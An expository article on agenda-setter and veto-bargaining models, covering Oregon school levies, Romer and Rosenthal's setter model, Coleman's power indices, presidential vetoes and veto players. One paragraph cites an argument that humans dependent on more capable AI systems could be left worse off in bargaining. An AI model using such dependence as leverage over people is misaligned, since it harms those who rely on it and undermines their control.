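# Agenda-setter models and when a veto becomes the power to dictate outcomes

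## Proposals, vetoes and the outcome if nobody agrees

An agenda-setter model describes a decision in which one party makes an offer, another accepts or refuses it, and a known outcome follows a refusal. Economists and political scientists use these models to study public budgets, legislation and bargaining. The proposer, also called the agenda setter or setter, decides which offer goes to the others. The responder is the party whose approval the offer needs, such as a person, a legislature or an electorate. The fallback, also called the status quo, reversion point or disagreement point, is the outcome if no proposal passes. A take-it-or-leave-it offer is one that the responder can accept or refuse but cannot amend or answer with another offer.

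In November 1981, for example, Oregon's Estacada School District, which had about 2,500 students, asked its voters for a $2.9 million tax increase. Education Week (1981) reported that they rejected it by an unofficial count of 1,784 to 1,635. They had already turned down four similar proposals in the past year. School employees received termination notices the day after the vote, and that Friday the superintendent closed the schools until further notice.

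Voters in Estacada could not choose an increase of $2 million that day. Residents who wanted no new tax and residents who wanted a smaller one to keep the schools open both had to vote "no", which was a vote for the fallback. How many there were of each cannot be determined from the count.

In that election, the school board chose the offer, the voters could refuse it, and state law had already settled what would happen if they did. An Oregon district could levy a certain statutory amount without a vote but needed voters' approval for anything above that, as Romer and Rosenthal (1978) explained in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, the paper that introduced the agenda-setter model.

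The power over the fallback is easy to overlook in most elections. In 1987 Oregon changed the fallback for school funding, while school boards kept the power to propose a budget and local voters kept the power to refuse it. Refusals had closed schools nine times since 1976, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. In May 1987 the state's voters approved a constitutional amendment, the "safety net", that let a district continue at the funding level its voters had last approved, so a refusal now meant less money rather than closed schools. When Hillsboro's voters rejected a $2.5 million levy that September, the district cut 50 teachers, reduced the number of classes students could take and stopped paying for sports. By then 37 of the state's 304 districts were running on the safety net, and the superintendent in Gresham complained that it had given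 communities "a false sense of security".

Local refusals still have these milder consequences. In May 2026, voters in Newberg, also in Oregon, rejected a school levy in a year when the district was $5.7 million short. OPB's *Despite hearty rejection of gas tax, Oregonians are far from sour* (2026) reported that the result was four furlough days and larger classes.

### Blocking power and directive power

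The voters of Estacada had blocking power, the ability to stop a change and so keep the fallback. Directive power is the ability to bring about the outcome one wants. A bloc of voters who wanted the schools to be cheaper but still open had blocking power but not directive power.

The school board was not much better placed. In Eagle Point, another Oregon town, the board proposed budgets of nearly $5 million five times between April and the following winter. Marmon reported for *Time* that the voters rejected all five and the schools shut. Only the board could propose a budget, but that power did not get its budget passed, at least while the voters were willing to live with the fallback.

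The sociologist James Coleman had drawn a similar distinction for voting bodies in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), which separated the formal power to prevent action from the formal power to initiate it. He measured both by going through every possible combination of yes and no votes. A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing combinations that the member could turn into a defeat by switching to no. A member's power to initiate action is the share of failing combinations that the member could turn into a victory by switching to yes.

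In a three-member committee that requires unanimity, each member has much more power to prevent action than to initiate it. The members can vote in eight ways, and the motion passes only when all three vote yes. Any member can block it by switching to no, so each has complete power to prevent action. The motion fails in the other seven cases, and a given member can make it pass by switching to yes in only one of them, where both colleagues voted yes. Each member's power to initiate action is therefore one in seven. These values are reversed for a fire alarm that any one of three people can set off. Each has complete power to initiate, but can prevent the alarm by holding back in only one of the seven combinations in which it would ring.

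Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, applied this to the International Monetary Fund, whose voting rules guarantee the United States a veto over certain important decisions. Leech pointed out that total power to prevent action on those decisions does not make the United States a dictator, because its power to initiate action need not be large.

Coleman's measures settle the point for votes on a fixed motion, but Coleman had in mind decisions whose consequences the members cannot bargain over. In a school budget or a treaty, the parties dispute the content of the offer itself. A party that can keep everyone at the fallback might agree to leave it only on its own terms, and those terms might be harsh if the others badly need to leave. A veto could therefore be worth far more than Coleman's measures suggest, or it could be worth no more than the right to keep the fallback in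 place. The question is when the power to block becomes the power to dictate the outcome.

People have begun to ask this about artificial intelligence, because they may come to depend on AI systems whose withdrawal would leave them badly off. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, which for humans can be less than they had before AI.

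### Ideal points and the median voter

To judge whether a party got its way, we need to specify what it wanted. The usual method is to draw the possible outcomes as points on a line. For a school budget, the line runs from zero on the left to a very large sum on the right, and a voter's ideal point is the outcome that voter likes best.

The models also need an assumption about how a voter ranks the other points on the line. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version. Under the weaker one, preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the voter prefers the nearer of two outcomes on the same side of the ideal point. Someone whose ideal budget is $5 million prefers $6 million to $8 million, and $4 million to $2 million. Single-peakedness does not determine how this voter ranks $4 million against $8 million, because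 those lie on opposite sides of the ideal, and a parent who dreads shortages may prefer the larger sum. Under the stronger assumption, the voter prefers the nearer outcome even when the two are on opposite sides, and so picks $4 million, which is $1 million from the ideal, over $8 million, which is $3 million away. This makes the models much easier to work with, but it also treats a budget that is $1 million too small as exactly as bad as one that is $1 million too large. Many parents would consider the smaller budget worse, and many taxpayers the larger one.

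Even the weaker assumption of single-peaked preferences can fail. A family that will pay for a private school unless the public schools are very good may like a generous public budget best and a tiny one second. Its preferences have two peaks because a middling budget would make it pay more tax for schools it still wouldn't use. Romer and Rosenthal thought single-peaked preferences likely where there are few private or parochial alternatives to the public schools, which limits where the model applies.

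When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's ideal beats every alternative in a majority vote. In an early work on the subject, *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, Bowen (1943) examined how individuals would vote on the quantity of a "social good". Duncan Black worked out the general case for committees in 1948. Suppose a town has five voters whose ideal school budgets are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 million dollars, so the median voter's ideal is 5. A budget of 5 beats any smaller one because it gets at least three votes, from the median voter and the two who want more. It also beats any larger one, with the votes of the median voter and the two who want less. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, goes through Black's proof, which is the same argument for any odd number of voters; with an even number, two middle positions can tie,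 and a chair may have to choose between them.

The argument doesn't depend on how extreme the other voters' preferences are. If the voter who wanted 9 million wanted 90 million instead, the town would still end up at 5 million.

Black proved that the median ideal wins every contest in which it is proposed, but he deliberately set aside the question of whether anyone would propose it. He assumed that somebody had already put the motions forward, and wrote, "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions" (reprinted in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*). The omission is harmless for a committee in which any member can move anything. Miller explains that, whatever the status quo, a majority of voters would gain from having the median ideal proposed, and it wins once one of them proposes it. Elections can also put the median ideal forward. Two candidates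 who compete for a majority each do best by promising what the median voter wants, so voters get that offer without having to propose it themselves.

Without competition, this reasoning fails at the first step. If a single body controls the proposals and never offers 5, the town never votes on 5, even though it would have won easily. The median voter can reject any proposal but, as Romer and Rosenthal stressed, cannot hold out until the right number appears, because no competitor exists to propose it. The voter can only choose between the current offer and the fallback.

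### Niskanen's bureau

The economist William Niskanen introduced the idea that a public body might use such a position to enlarge its own budget. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he argued that salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all grow with a bureau's budget, as does the ability to make changes in the public interest, so high-minded and selfish officials will both want more money. He also assumed that a bureau offers a whole program for a whole budget, unlike a shop, which sells by the unit to customers who stop buying when one more is not worth the price. This gives the bureau the market power of a monopolist who presents buyers with an all-or-nothing choice, and it can ask for nearly everything the program is worth to them. In Niskanen's worked example, the bureau produced about two-thirds more than a competitive industry with the same demand and costs,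 and the public got no net benefit from the service. In a 1971 book, he concluded that most bureaus are too large and exploit their sponsors.

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected to this as an account of legislatures. They argued that Niskanen's legislature in effect tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of service and then lets the bureau pick, which no sensible buyer does. Niskanen's answer was that committees that favor high spending bring the full legislature a single budget to accept or reject. But then the committee controls the agenda, not the bureau, and Miller and Moe noted that research on congressional appropriations had found the committees rather frugal. They did think the model fitted local school boards that put a tax proposal before voters. They considered this perhaps the clearest case of take-it-or-leave-it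 control, because a large electorate is comparatively passive and cannot write a proposal of its own.

Romer and Rosenthal had taken up that case, and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, later named Niskanen's book as the motivation for their model. They kept the single-peaked voters and the majority vote from the median-voter tradition but replaced the competing proposals with one proposer who wants the largest budget that can pass. They had in mind somebody like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools and may also enjoy running a large agency. They granted that few officials literally maximize budgets, but made the assumption because it isolates the effect of controlling the agenda. The setting was common enough to be worth modeling. By one count they cited, 22 American states required referendums on local school taxes and budgets.

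They wrote that the law generally sets the fallback, for example at zero spending or last year's budget, and that the proposer cannot change it. Their proposer therefore has only one of the three powers at work in Estacada, the power to choose the offer.

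## How a bad fallback gives power to whoever makes the only offer

Suppose a school superintendent has to get next year's budget past a town council that votes as one. The council's ideal budget is $40 million and the superintendent's is $70 million. The superintendent can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the council refuses, the schools get a fallback budget that state law has already set. The more the council dislikes that fallback, the more the superintendent can get, up to the full $70 million.

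Economists solve a game like this by backward induction, working out the last decision first and then what someone who foresaw it would do one step earlier. Here, the council makes the last decision. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, go through the same steps for a Congress that sends bills to a president. In their notation, the responder's ideal point is *p*, the proposer's ideal point is *c* and the fallback is *q*. Each side judges an outcome only by its distance from its own ideal point.

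### The responder's limit and the proposer's offer

If the fallback is $20 million, the council will accept any budget from $20 million to $60 million, because every budget in that range is at least as close to its ideal of $40 million as the fallback is. This range is the council's acceptance set, the outcomes it likes at least as much as the fallback. For an ideal of *p* and any lower fallback *q*, the acceptance set extends *p* − *q* on either side of the ideal, so it runs from *q* to 2*p* − *q*.

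The superintendent foresees this and looks for the best budget in the acceptance set. If *c* is in the set, the superintendent simply offers *c*. If *c* is above the top of the set, the best offer that can pass is the top itself. When the fallback is below *p*, therefore:

outcome = the smaller of *c* and 2*p* − *q*

At 2*p* − *q* the council is indifferent between the offer and the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that an indifferent voter votes yes. The assumption matters little, because the superintendent could ask for a dollar less and win the vote without it.

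The table gives the results for several fallbacks, in millions of dollars, with *p* = 40 and *c* = 70.

| Fallback | Budgets the council would accept | Outcome | Council's distance from its ideal at the fallback | Council's distance from its ideal at the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 to 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
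| 50 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 0 to 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 |

With fallbacks of 30, 20 and 10 million, the superintendent gets budgets of 50, 60 and 70 million. Each million taken off the fallback adds a million to the outcome. The council ends up as badly off as if it had refused, even though both sides would have preferred 40 million, the council's ideal, to any of those fallbacks. A change in the council's ideal has twice the effect of an equal change in the fallback. If the ideal rose from 40 to 41 million while the fallback stayed at 20 million, the superintendent could get 62 million instead of 60 million.

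Lowering the fallback below 10 doesn't raise the budget any further. At a fallback of zero, the council would accept a budget as high as 80, but the superintendent wants less than that. This is the only reason the council is better off, by 10, accepting the offer than refusing it.

With a fallback of 50, the budget stays at 50. The council wants a smaller budget and the superintendent wants a larger one, so any change that helps one hurts the other. The same is true of every fallback between their ideal points. In all these cases, the superintendent still has a monopoly on proposals but gains nothing from it.

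The superintendent's choice in that position depends on small details. Cameron and McCarty reason that if making a proposal is even slightly burdensome, the proposer won't make one that is sure to fail. Lupia (2004), in a set of lecture slides titled *A bridge from extensive form games to spatial models*, considers a responder who might accept by mistake. The proposer should then ask for its full ideal in case that happens. The budget almost certainly stays at 50 either way.

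The fallback might be 90 if the law carried over an unusually large budget from last year. Both sides now want a cut. The council wants 40 but can't propose it, and it prefers 70 to 90, so the superintendent offers 70 and gets it. A fallback can be bad for the responder by being too high as well as too low.

Cameron and McCarty call the regime accommodating when the proposer's ideal can pass, compromising when the proposer has to stop at the responder's limit, and recalcitrant when no change the proposer wants can pass. These names describe the responder's situation rather than its temperament, so the same council is accommodating when the fallback is 10 and recalcitrant when it is 50.

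### How bad is bad enough?

The superintendent has blocking power whatever the fallback, because only a budget the superintendent offers can replace it. This becomes directive power when the fallback is at least as far from the council's ideal as the superintendent's ideal is, or |*q* − *p*| ≥ |*c* − *p*|. For a fallback below *p*, the condition is *q* ≤ 2*p* − *c*, so here the fallback must be at most 2 × 40 − 70 = 10.

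How bad the fallback must be therefore depends on what the proposer wants. A superintendent who wanted only $45 million could get all of it with a fallback of $35 million, which would cause little hardship. But $90 million would be out of reach even with the lowest possible fallback, a budget of zero that closed the schools, because this council would then accept at most $80 million.

The distances matter only because the example assumes that the council dislikes shortages and excesses equally. A council that feared shortages more might accept $100 million to avoid a budget of $10 million. In general, the proposer can get its ideal if the responder likes it at least as much as the fallback. The responder doesn't have to like it much, or prefer it to other budgets that nobody has offered.

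The superintendent wins at a fallback of 10 because the superintendent moves first and has no decisions left to make when the council votes. The council has to choose between 70 and 10, and how much the superintendent would hate 10 has no bearing on that choice. In ordinary haggling, one would expect the side that fears a breakdown more to give more ground. Here that side is the superintendent, since a refusal would leave the superintendent 60 away from the ideal budget and the council only 30 away from its own.

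The same reasoning applies when the proposer wants less than the responder does. In one of Lupia's exercises, the fallback is 9, the responder's ideal is 7 and the proposer's is 3. The responder will accept anything from 5 to 9, so the proposer gets 5. Lupia uses the model to counter the idea that control of the agenda gives unlimited power, and in this exercise the proposer ends up two units short of its ideal.

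Later theorists often place the fallback at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1, as Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) do in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. With full information, their proposer gets twice the responder's ideal, or 1 once that ideal passes one half. This is the same formula with *q* = 0 and *c* = 1. The model is still a standard starting point, and *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) covers it as one case of a more general theory of proposals.

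Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) point out in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that parties with single-peaked preferences share some interests, whereas people dividing a dollar do not. The council and the superintendent, for example, both want the schools to have more than $10 million. Cameron and McCarty make a related comparison with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The ultimatum game resembles only the compromising regime. Each player wants the whole sum, and there is no equivalent of the fallback of 50, at which a proposer is stuck.

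### From one responder to an electorate

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the responder is an electorate, and the proposer wants the largest budget that can pass. Each voter's limit is the largest budget he or she would still accept over the fallback. The proposer needs half the votes, so it looks for the largest budget that at least half the voters will accept.

Their Proposition 1 compares two fallbacks, one of which is at least as good as the other for every voter and strictly better for someone. If a majority would approve some increase in both cases, the budget that passes under the worse fallback is at least as large as the one that passes under the better fallback. Any voter who prefers a budget to the better fallback also prefers it to the worse one. The proposer could therefore get the same budget approved under the worse fallback, and perhaps a larger one.

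But voters seldom agree on which fallback is better. When a fallback budget drops from $4 million to $3 million, voters who want to spend less on schools are pleased. Proposition 2 covers this case, provided that the fallback and the proposal would use the same tax system and the fallback is below the median voter's ideal. Lowering the fallback then leads to an approved budget at least as high as before, even if some voters prefer the lower fallback.

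The proposer cannot lose votes when the fallback drops. Suppose someone would vote for a budget of $6 million over a fallback of $4 million. With single-peaked preferences, that person's ideal must be above $4 million, so a fallback of $3 million is worse for them and they will still vote for the $6 million. The voters who prefer the lower fallback were already going to vote no. This argument needs only single-peaked preferences, so it holds even if voters mind shortages more than excesses.

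In the town from the previous section, the five voters have ideal budgets of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 million dollars. If they judge a budget only by its distance from their ideal, then with a fallback of 4 million the median voter will accept up to 6 million. The two who want more will accept even larger budgets, so 6 million passes. With a fallback of 3 million, the median voter will accept up to 7 million, so 7 million passes. The voter whose ideal is 2 million prefers the lower fallback but ends up with a larger budget because of it.

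When the fallback is at or above the median ideal, a budget-maximizing proposer can do no better than keep it, since no majority will vote for more. So whether the fallback is above or below the median ideal, the final budget exceeds that ideal by the same amount that the fallback differs from it. The town gets its median ideal of 5 only if the fallback is 5.

Romer and Rosenthal also considered a proposer who does not want unlimited spending, such as the group of voters with the highest ideal budget. The solution is the same except that the budget never exceeds that group's ideal. If the group could pass a larger budget, it could also pass its ideal, because every voter would prefer the smaller one.

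### When voters gain by giving up a vote

Romer and Rosenthal showed that a large majority of taxpayers can be better off if the proposer may levy some tax without a vote than if every dollar of tax requires one.

Suppose the five-voter town requires voters to approve all school taxes. If they refuse, the town has no school taxes and no schools, so the fallback is zero. The median voter, who wants to spend 5, will accept up to 10 to avoid that, so the proposer gets 10. If the school board can instead levy 3 without a vote, the fallback rises to 3, the median voter's limit drops to 7, and the proposer gets 7. Every voter except the one whose ideal is 9 prefers 7 to 10.

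If the board could levy 5 without a vote, the town would get the median voter's ideal budget. A higher limit wouldn't help voters further, because a board that could levy 8 on its own would do so, and a majority couldn't lower the levy without being able to make its own proposal. The paradox is therefore not a reason to let officials tax as they like. A vote on the whole budget protects taxpayers poorly when rejecting it means having no schools. A modest guaranteed budget protects them better because they can reject the board's proposal and still have schools.

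Oregon's 1987 safety net was a change of this kind. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that it sharply limited the proposer's ability to use the fallback as a threat.

### The old bridge

In Romer and Rosenthal's main example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. A special tax would pay for the new bridge, which would require demolishing the old one. The department wants to spend as much as it can. The town has three voters, and the fallback is the old bridge in its present condition.

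The department needs two votes out of three, so it asks for the second-highest of the maximum amounts that the voters would accept. These invented numbers illustrate the argument. Ann's ideal new bridge costs $3 million, Bob's $6 million and Carla's $9 million. When the old bridge is close to collapse, Ann would vote for anything up to $13 million, Bob up to $12 million and Carla up to $11 million. The department asks for $12 million, and Ann and Bob vote yes. All three voters would have preferred to spend $9 million, but that option was not put to a vote.

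Suppose instead that the old bridge has had some repairs, and the limits are now $8 million for Ann, $7 million for Bob and $10 million for Carla. The department can get only $8 million, with the votes of Ann and Carla. The approved cost has dropped by a third, although the voters' ideas of a good new bridge haven't changed.

Romer and Rosenthal contrasted this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would count the loss of the old bridge as a cost of replacing it. If the project is still worthwhile, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on how good the old one was. But under a controlled agenda, the old bridge's quality does affect the size of the new one, and a department that wants to spend a lot does best when the old bridge is in terrible shape.

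The voter who sets the department's limit also changes. In the numbers above, it is Bob when the old bridge is failing and Ann, who wants the cheapest replacement, after the repairs. In Romer and Rosenthal's diagram, the decisive voter changes four times as the old bridge improves. Romer and Rosenthal thought it misleading to give the critical role to voters with middling demand, as Niskanen and others had, because those voters have that role only when preferences have particular shapes. One such shape is symmetric, so that only the distance from a voter's ideal matters, which is why the median voter could represent the whole town earlier. A proposer facing a real electorate has to know each voter's ideal and how steeply the voter's satisfaction falls away from it.

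The example also gives a reason to favor agenda control. If anyone could propose anything, the old bridge could keep the voting from ever settling. At a certain level of repair, Ann and Carla would both prefer it to Bob's $6 million bridge. Some other new bridge might beat the old one, and Bob's would beat that other bridge. No option would then defeat all the rest, even though everyone's preferences over the cost of a new bridge are single-peaked. With one proposer and one vote, the town always reaches a decision, though Romer and Rosenthal noted that having a dictator also makes deciding easy.

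### Zero-base budgeting

In the mid-1970s, many members of Congress wanted federal programs to be justified from scratch. The bill that Romer and Rosenthal discussed, the Government Economy and Spending Reform Act of 1976, would have required programs to be reauthorized every few years and given a "zero-base" review. Its supporters hoped that programs nobody could defend would lapse.

Romer and Rosenthal suggested that zero-base budgeting might raise spending on programs people wanted to keep. Under ordinary budgeting, a legislature that refuses an agency's request might fall back on something like last year's budget. Under zero-base budgeting it would fall back on nothing, which few majorities would accept for the courts or national defense. An agency that controlled the proposal could then ask for more than before, so they thought it might welcome the reform. They concluded that a fallback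 above zero would control the budget better for important areas of spending.

They acknowledged that this went beyond their formal model. They said the danger was greatest if the work of reviewing everything, or a crisis such as Vietnam or Watergate, overwhelmed the congressional committees and made them lax. A committee that could write its own version of the budget would not face a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

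Congress never tried this on a large scale. A successor bill passed the Senate 87 to 1 in 1978 but did not become law, and interest faded in the 1980s (McMurtry 2002, *Federal Sunset Proposals*). The states went further with "sunset" laws, under which an agency ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. Twelve of those states had stopped using them by 1990, partly because of the cost of the reviews and lobbying by interested groups. Texas, one of the more successful cases, abolished 44 agencies between 1978 and 2001, though it nearly abolished its sunset commission in 1993.

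The later evidence does not show the increase in spending that Romer and Rosenthal feared. In *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, Waller (2009) found that sunset programs reduced state spending while the level of services rose. Waller attributed this to legislators' closer oversight of officials rather than to the closing of obsolete agencies, and found the effect strongest in states that reviewed all their agencies. This is fairly close to Romer and Rosenthal's condition, since they expected an attentive legislature to be safe from such an increase.

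A sunset law can also put the agency in the responder's position. In *Get in line*, Baugus, Bose and Jacob (2021) discuss such laws as a tool that legislatures use to assert themselves against the executive branch. If the legislature writes the terms of renewal, the agency dreads the fallback and cannot choose the offer. The deadline then strengthens the legislature for the same reason it would strengthen an agency that controlled the proposal.

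### What the result assumes

Rosenthal later wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The formula for the outcome depends on all of that structure, especially four of the assumptions.

Only the superintendent can make an offer. If a council member could counter the superintendent's $60 million with $50 million, the council would take the lower offer, and further competition would push the budget toward $40 million. Romer and Rosenthal compared the proposer to a monopolist behind barriers to entry. They observed that voters who want low spending would gain a great deal by breaking the monopoly, but organizing to do so could be expensive. They left open whether competition for the proposer's position would restore the median voter's ideal or leave some monopoly power intact.

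The model has only one vote, so it leaves out the possibility that a council would turn down $60 million in May in the hope of a better offer in June. Romer and Rosenthal considered a sequence of elections, along with uncertain turnout, the following year in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979).

In the model, the proposer knows exactly what the responder will accept. In the example with a fallback of 20, the superintendent asks for 60 and gets it, but a superintendent who misjudged the limit and asked for 61 would get 20. Because the proposer never makes this mistake, voters never refuse an offer that the proposer hoped to pass. The voters of Estacada refused five in about a year, so something in that town did not fit the model. An obvious possible reason is that the proposer didn't know what the voters would accept. A veto can also affect the outcome without being used. With a fallback of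 30, the council's ability to refuse keeps the budget at 50 instead of 70.

Finally, the law fixes the fallback, and the proposer cannot change it. In Oregon, the amount a district could levy without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a large 1916 base would spend less in the 1970s than districts with a small one, because their voters had less to lose by rejecting a proposal. If the superintendent in the example could lower the fallback from 30 to 10, the approved budget would rise from 50 to 70, even though neither side's preferences had changed.

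## What a veto achieves when someone else makes the proposals

Suppose the council and the superintendent in the school-budget example swap roles. The council still wants a budget of $40 million and the superintendent still wants $70 million, but the council makes the only offer and the superintendent can accept or refuse it. If the fallback is $10 million, the superintendent will accept anything from $10 million to $130 million, so the council offers $40 million and gets the budget it would have chosen alone, even though the superintendent has an absolute veto.

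The table gives the budget under three arrangements, in millions of dollars.

| Fallback | Council decides alone | Council proposes, superintendent can refuse | Superintendent proposes, council can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 40 | 50 | 70 |

With a fallback of 10, the veto does nothing for the superintendent, because refusing the council's proposal of 40 would bring something worse. With a fallback of 50, it prevents a cut. With a fallback of 90, both sides want a smaller budget, and the superintendent will accept anything from 50 to 90, so the council picks 50. The veto keeps $10 million in the budget that the council would otherwise have cut, but the superintendent is still $20 million away from the ideal of 70, as far as at the fallback.

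The right to propose is worth a further $30 million to the superintendent when the fallback is 10, $20 million when it is 90, and nothing when it is 50 or 70. When the fallback lies between the two sides' ideal budgets, it doesn't matter who drafts the budget, since neither side will accept the other's changes. When the fallback is bad for both sides, a sole proposer has much more power than someone who can only veto.

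The superintendent gets the full 70 by veto alone only when the fallback is already 70. At any other fallback, the superintendent would accept a range of budgets centered on 70, and the council picks the one nearest to 40. So a veto gives its holder directive power only if the fallback is what the holder wants or the proposer wants the same thing as the holder.

The Roman historian Livy made this point about the tribunes of the common people, in a passage quoted in *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002). The tribunes could veto, but the other party held the executive power, and Livy thought the common people would never have an equal share in government until they could hold that power too.

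### The president and the override pivot

The American president is a vetoer of this kind, but two-thirds of each house of Congress can override a veto. Cameron and McCarty treat Congress as a single proposer and add another player called the override pivot, the legislator whose vote decides whether an override succeeds.

Suppose the nine members of a legislature have ideal budgets for a program of 20, 30, 40, 45, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 million dollars. The median member, who wants 70, writes the bill. The president wants 40, and the budget will be 30 if no bill becomes law. An override needs six votes, so the pivot is the member who wants 45, the least eager of the six who want the most.

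The president would accept a budget up to 50, and the pivot would accept one up to 60. Congress needs only one of them, because a bill the president vetoes still becomes law if the pivot supports it. Congress therefore passes a budget of 60. The president prefers the fallback, which is 10 away from the president's ideal, to the new budget, which is 20 away. Political scientists call this outcome "rolling" the president.

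If the pivot wanted only 35, it would accept no more than 40. Congress would then do better to satisfy the president by passing a budget of 50. In general, when the fallback is below all the ideal points, Congress gets its own ideal or the higher of the two limits, whichever is smaller. The override can only weaken the president, and it does so when the pivot would accept a larger budget than the president would.

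The president vetoes nothing in either case, because Congress, like the superintendent earlier, knows which offers would fail. Cameron and McCarty also assume that a president who is sure to lose an override signs the bill, since losing is at least slightly worse than signing. But if the president had no veto power, Congress would have passed a budget of 70, so the unused veto has moved the result by 10 or 20. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can learn nothing about how much power the veto confers from the number of vetoes.

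One suggestion is to count rolls, the cases in which Congress enacts a law the president opposes. Some scholars have argued that American presidents of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries deferred to the legislature and used the veto only to protect the Constitution. If so, Congress should have rolled presidents more often in that period than later. The position of the override pivot should also have begun to matter only once presidents were using the veto to influence policy. The usual explanation for vetoes is that Congress is unsure what presidents will accept.

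### A veto can hold spending down but not push it up

Federal budgets are a good test of this reasoning because the same president can want to spend more than Congress on one agency and less on another. Kiewiet and McCubbins (1988), in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, used them to examine whether a veto is equally useful in both cases.

They first had to establish the fallback, which is the budget an agency gets if Congress and the president haven't agreed on one when the fiscal year begins. Legally, that budget is zero. In practice, Congress passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution. For over a century, the House Appropriations Committee had usually written these to let an agency spend at last year's rate or at the rate in the bills that had passed so far, whichever was lowest. The realistic fallback was therefore a low budget rather than zero.

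A president who wants to give an agency more money than Congress does is then in the position of the superintendent with a fallback of 10. A veto would leave the agency with less money, so Congress can ignore a veto threat. A president who wants to give the agency less than Congress does may prefer the stopgap to the bill, so Congress may have to trim the bill to get it signed.

Kiewiet and McCubbins collected the president's requests and the final appropriations for 43 agencies from fiscal 1948 to 1979, 1,230 cases in all. They couldn't observe how much Congress ideally wanted to spend. But in their model the final figure always falls between the amounts the two sides ideally wanted, so a request above the final figure means that the president wanted more than Congress did. This inference assumes that the requests are honest. They acknowledged that a president who wants less than Congress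 might gain by pretending to want even less, but they expected Congress to learn to recognize the pretense.

A request that was 1 percent higher went with an appropriation about 1 percent higher when the president wanted less than Congress, but only about 0.46 percent higher when the president wanted more. By contrast, a 10 percent increase in Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee raised appropriations by about 2 percent when the president wanted more than Congress, and by almost nothing when the president wanted less.

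The estimate of 0.46 is a problem for the model, which implied zero. Kiewiet and McCubbins pointed out that presidents can also sway public opinion and grant favors. Appropriations bills cover many agencies at once, so a president might accept a higher figure for one in return for a higher figure for another. Sorting cases by whether the request exceeded the appropriation could itself produce a difference between the groups, so Kiewiet and McCubbins instead used an estimated probability for each case. They described their statistical substitute for the president's request as only adequate. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its exact size.

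Actual vetoes fit this pattern. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in those years, and never because a bill spent too little. Jimmy Carter vetoed a 1978 public works bill that spent less than he had asked for, but his objection was that its new projects would cost more in the long run.

Kiewiet and McCubbins noted that this made Republican presidents look stronger than Democratic ones on domestic spending, where Republicans more often wanted to spend less than Congress did. On defense, Ronald Reagan wanted to spend more than Congress did, so he depended on what it was willing to give. Congress granted nearly all of the 26 percent increase he sought for fiscal 1982, but when he asked for 17 percent for fiscal 1986, it gave him 1 percent.

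A high fallback would reverse the advantage. Kiewiet and McCubbins gave the example of farm price supports. Without a new law, these reverted to levels set in a 1938 act, which were far above those in force. A president who wanted higher supports than Congress did could therefore gain from a veto, while one who wanted lower supports could not.

### More vetoes leave the proposer less to choose from

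Many decisions need more than two actors to agree. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) introduced the term veto player for any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the fallback. A constitution creates some veto players, such as the American president, House and Senate. Party politics creates others, such as the parties in a coalition government, any of which can stop a bill by withdrawing its support. The winset is the set of outcomes that all the required veto players prefer to the fallback.

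If the school budget has a fallback of $20 million, the superintendent will accept anything from $20 million to $120 million and the council anything from $20 million to $60 million. The winset, the range both will accept, is therefore $20 million to $60 million. The superintendent would propose $60 million and the council $40 million, so the choice of proposer changes the budget by $20 million.

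Suppose a finance board with an ideal of 25 must also agree. It will accept nothing above 30, so the winset shrinks to the range from 20 to 30. The superintendent and the council would both propose 30, and the board would propose 25. The choice of proposer now changes the budget by at most $5 million. If the board's ideal were 15, it would refuse every increase and the others would refuse every cut, so the budget would stay at 20 whoever made the proposal.

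Tsebelis uses "policy stability" to mean the difficulty of moving far from the fallback. Stability rises when there are more veto players or their ideal policies are further apart, and this reduces the proposer's advantage by leaving fewer outcomes to choose from. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the superintendent faces a single council and is weak only if that council likes the fallback. With several veto players, any one who likes the fallback can stop the superintendent, even if all the others badly want to leave it.

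An extra veto player doesn't always change the outcome. A finance board with an ideal of 55 would accept anything from 20 to 90, which includes everything the council and the superintendent can agree on. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed, and warns that simply counting a country's veto players can mislead.

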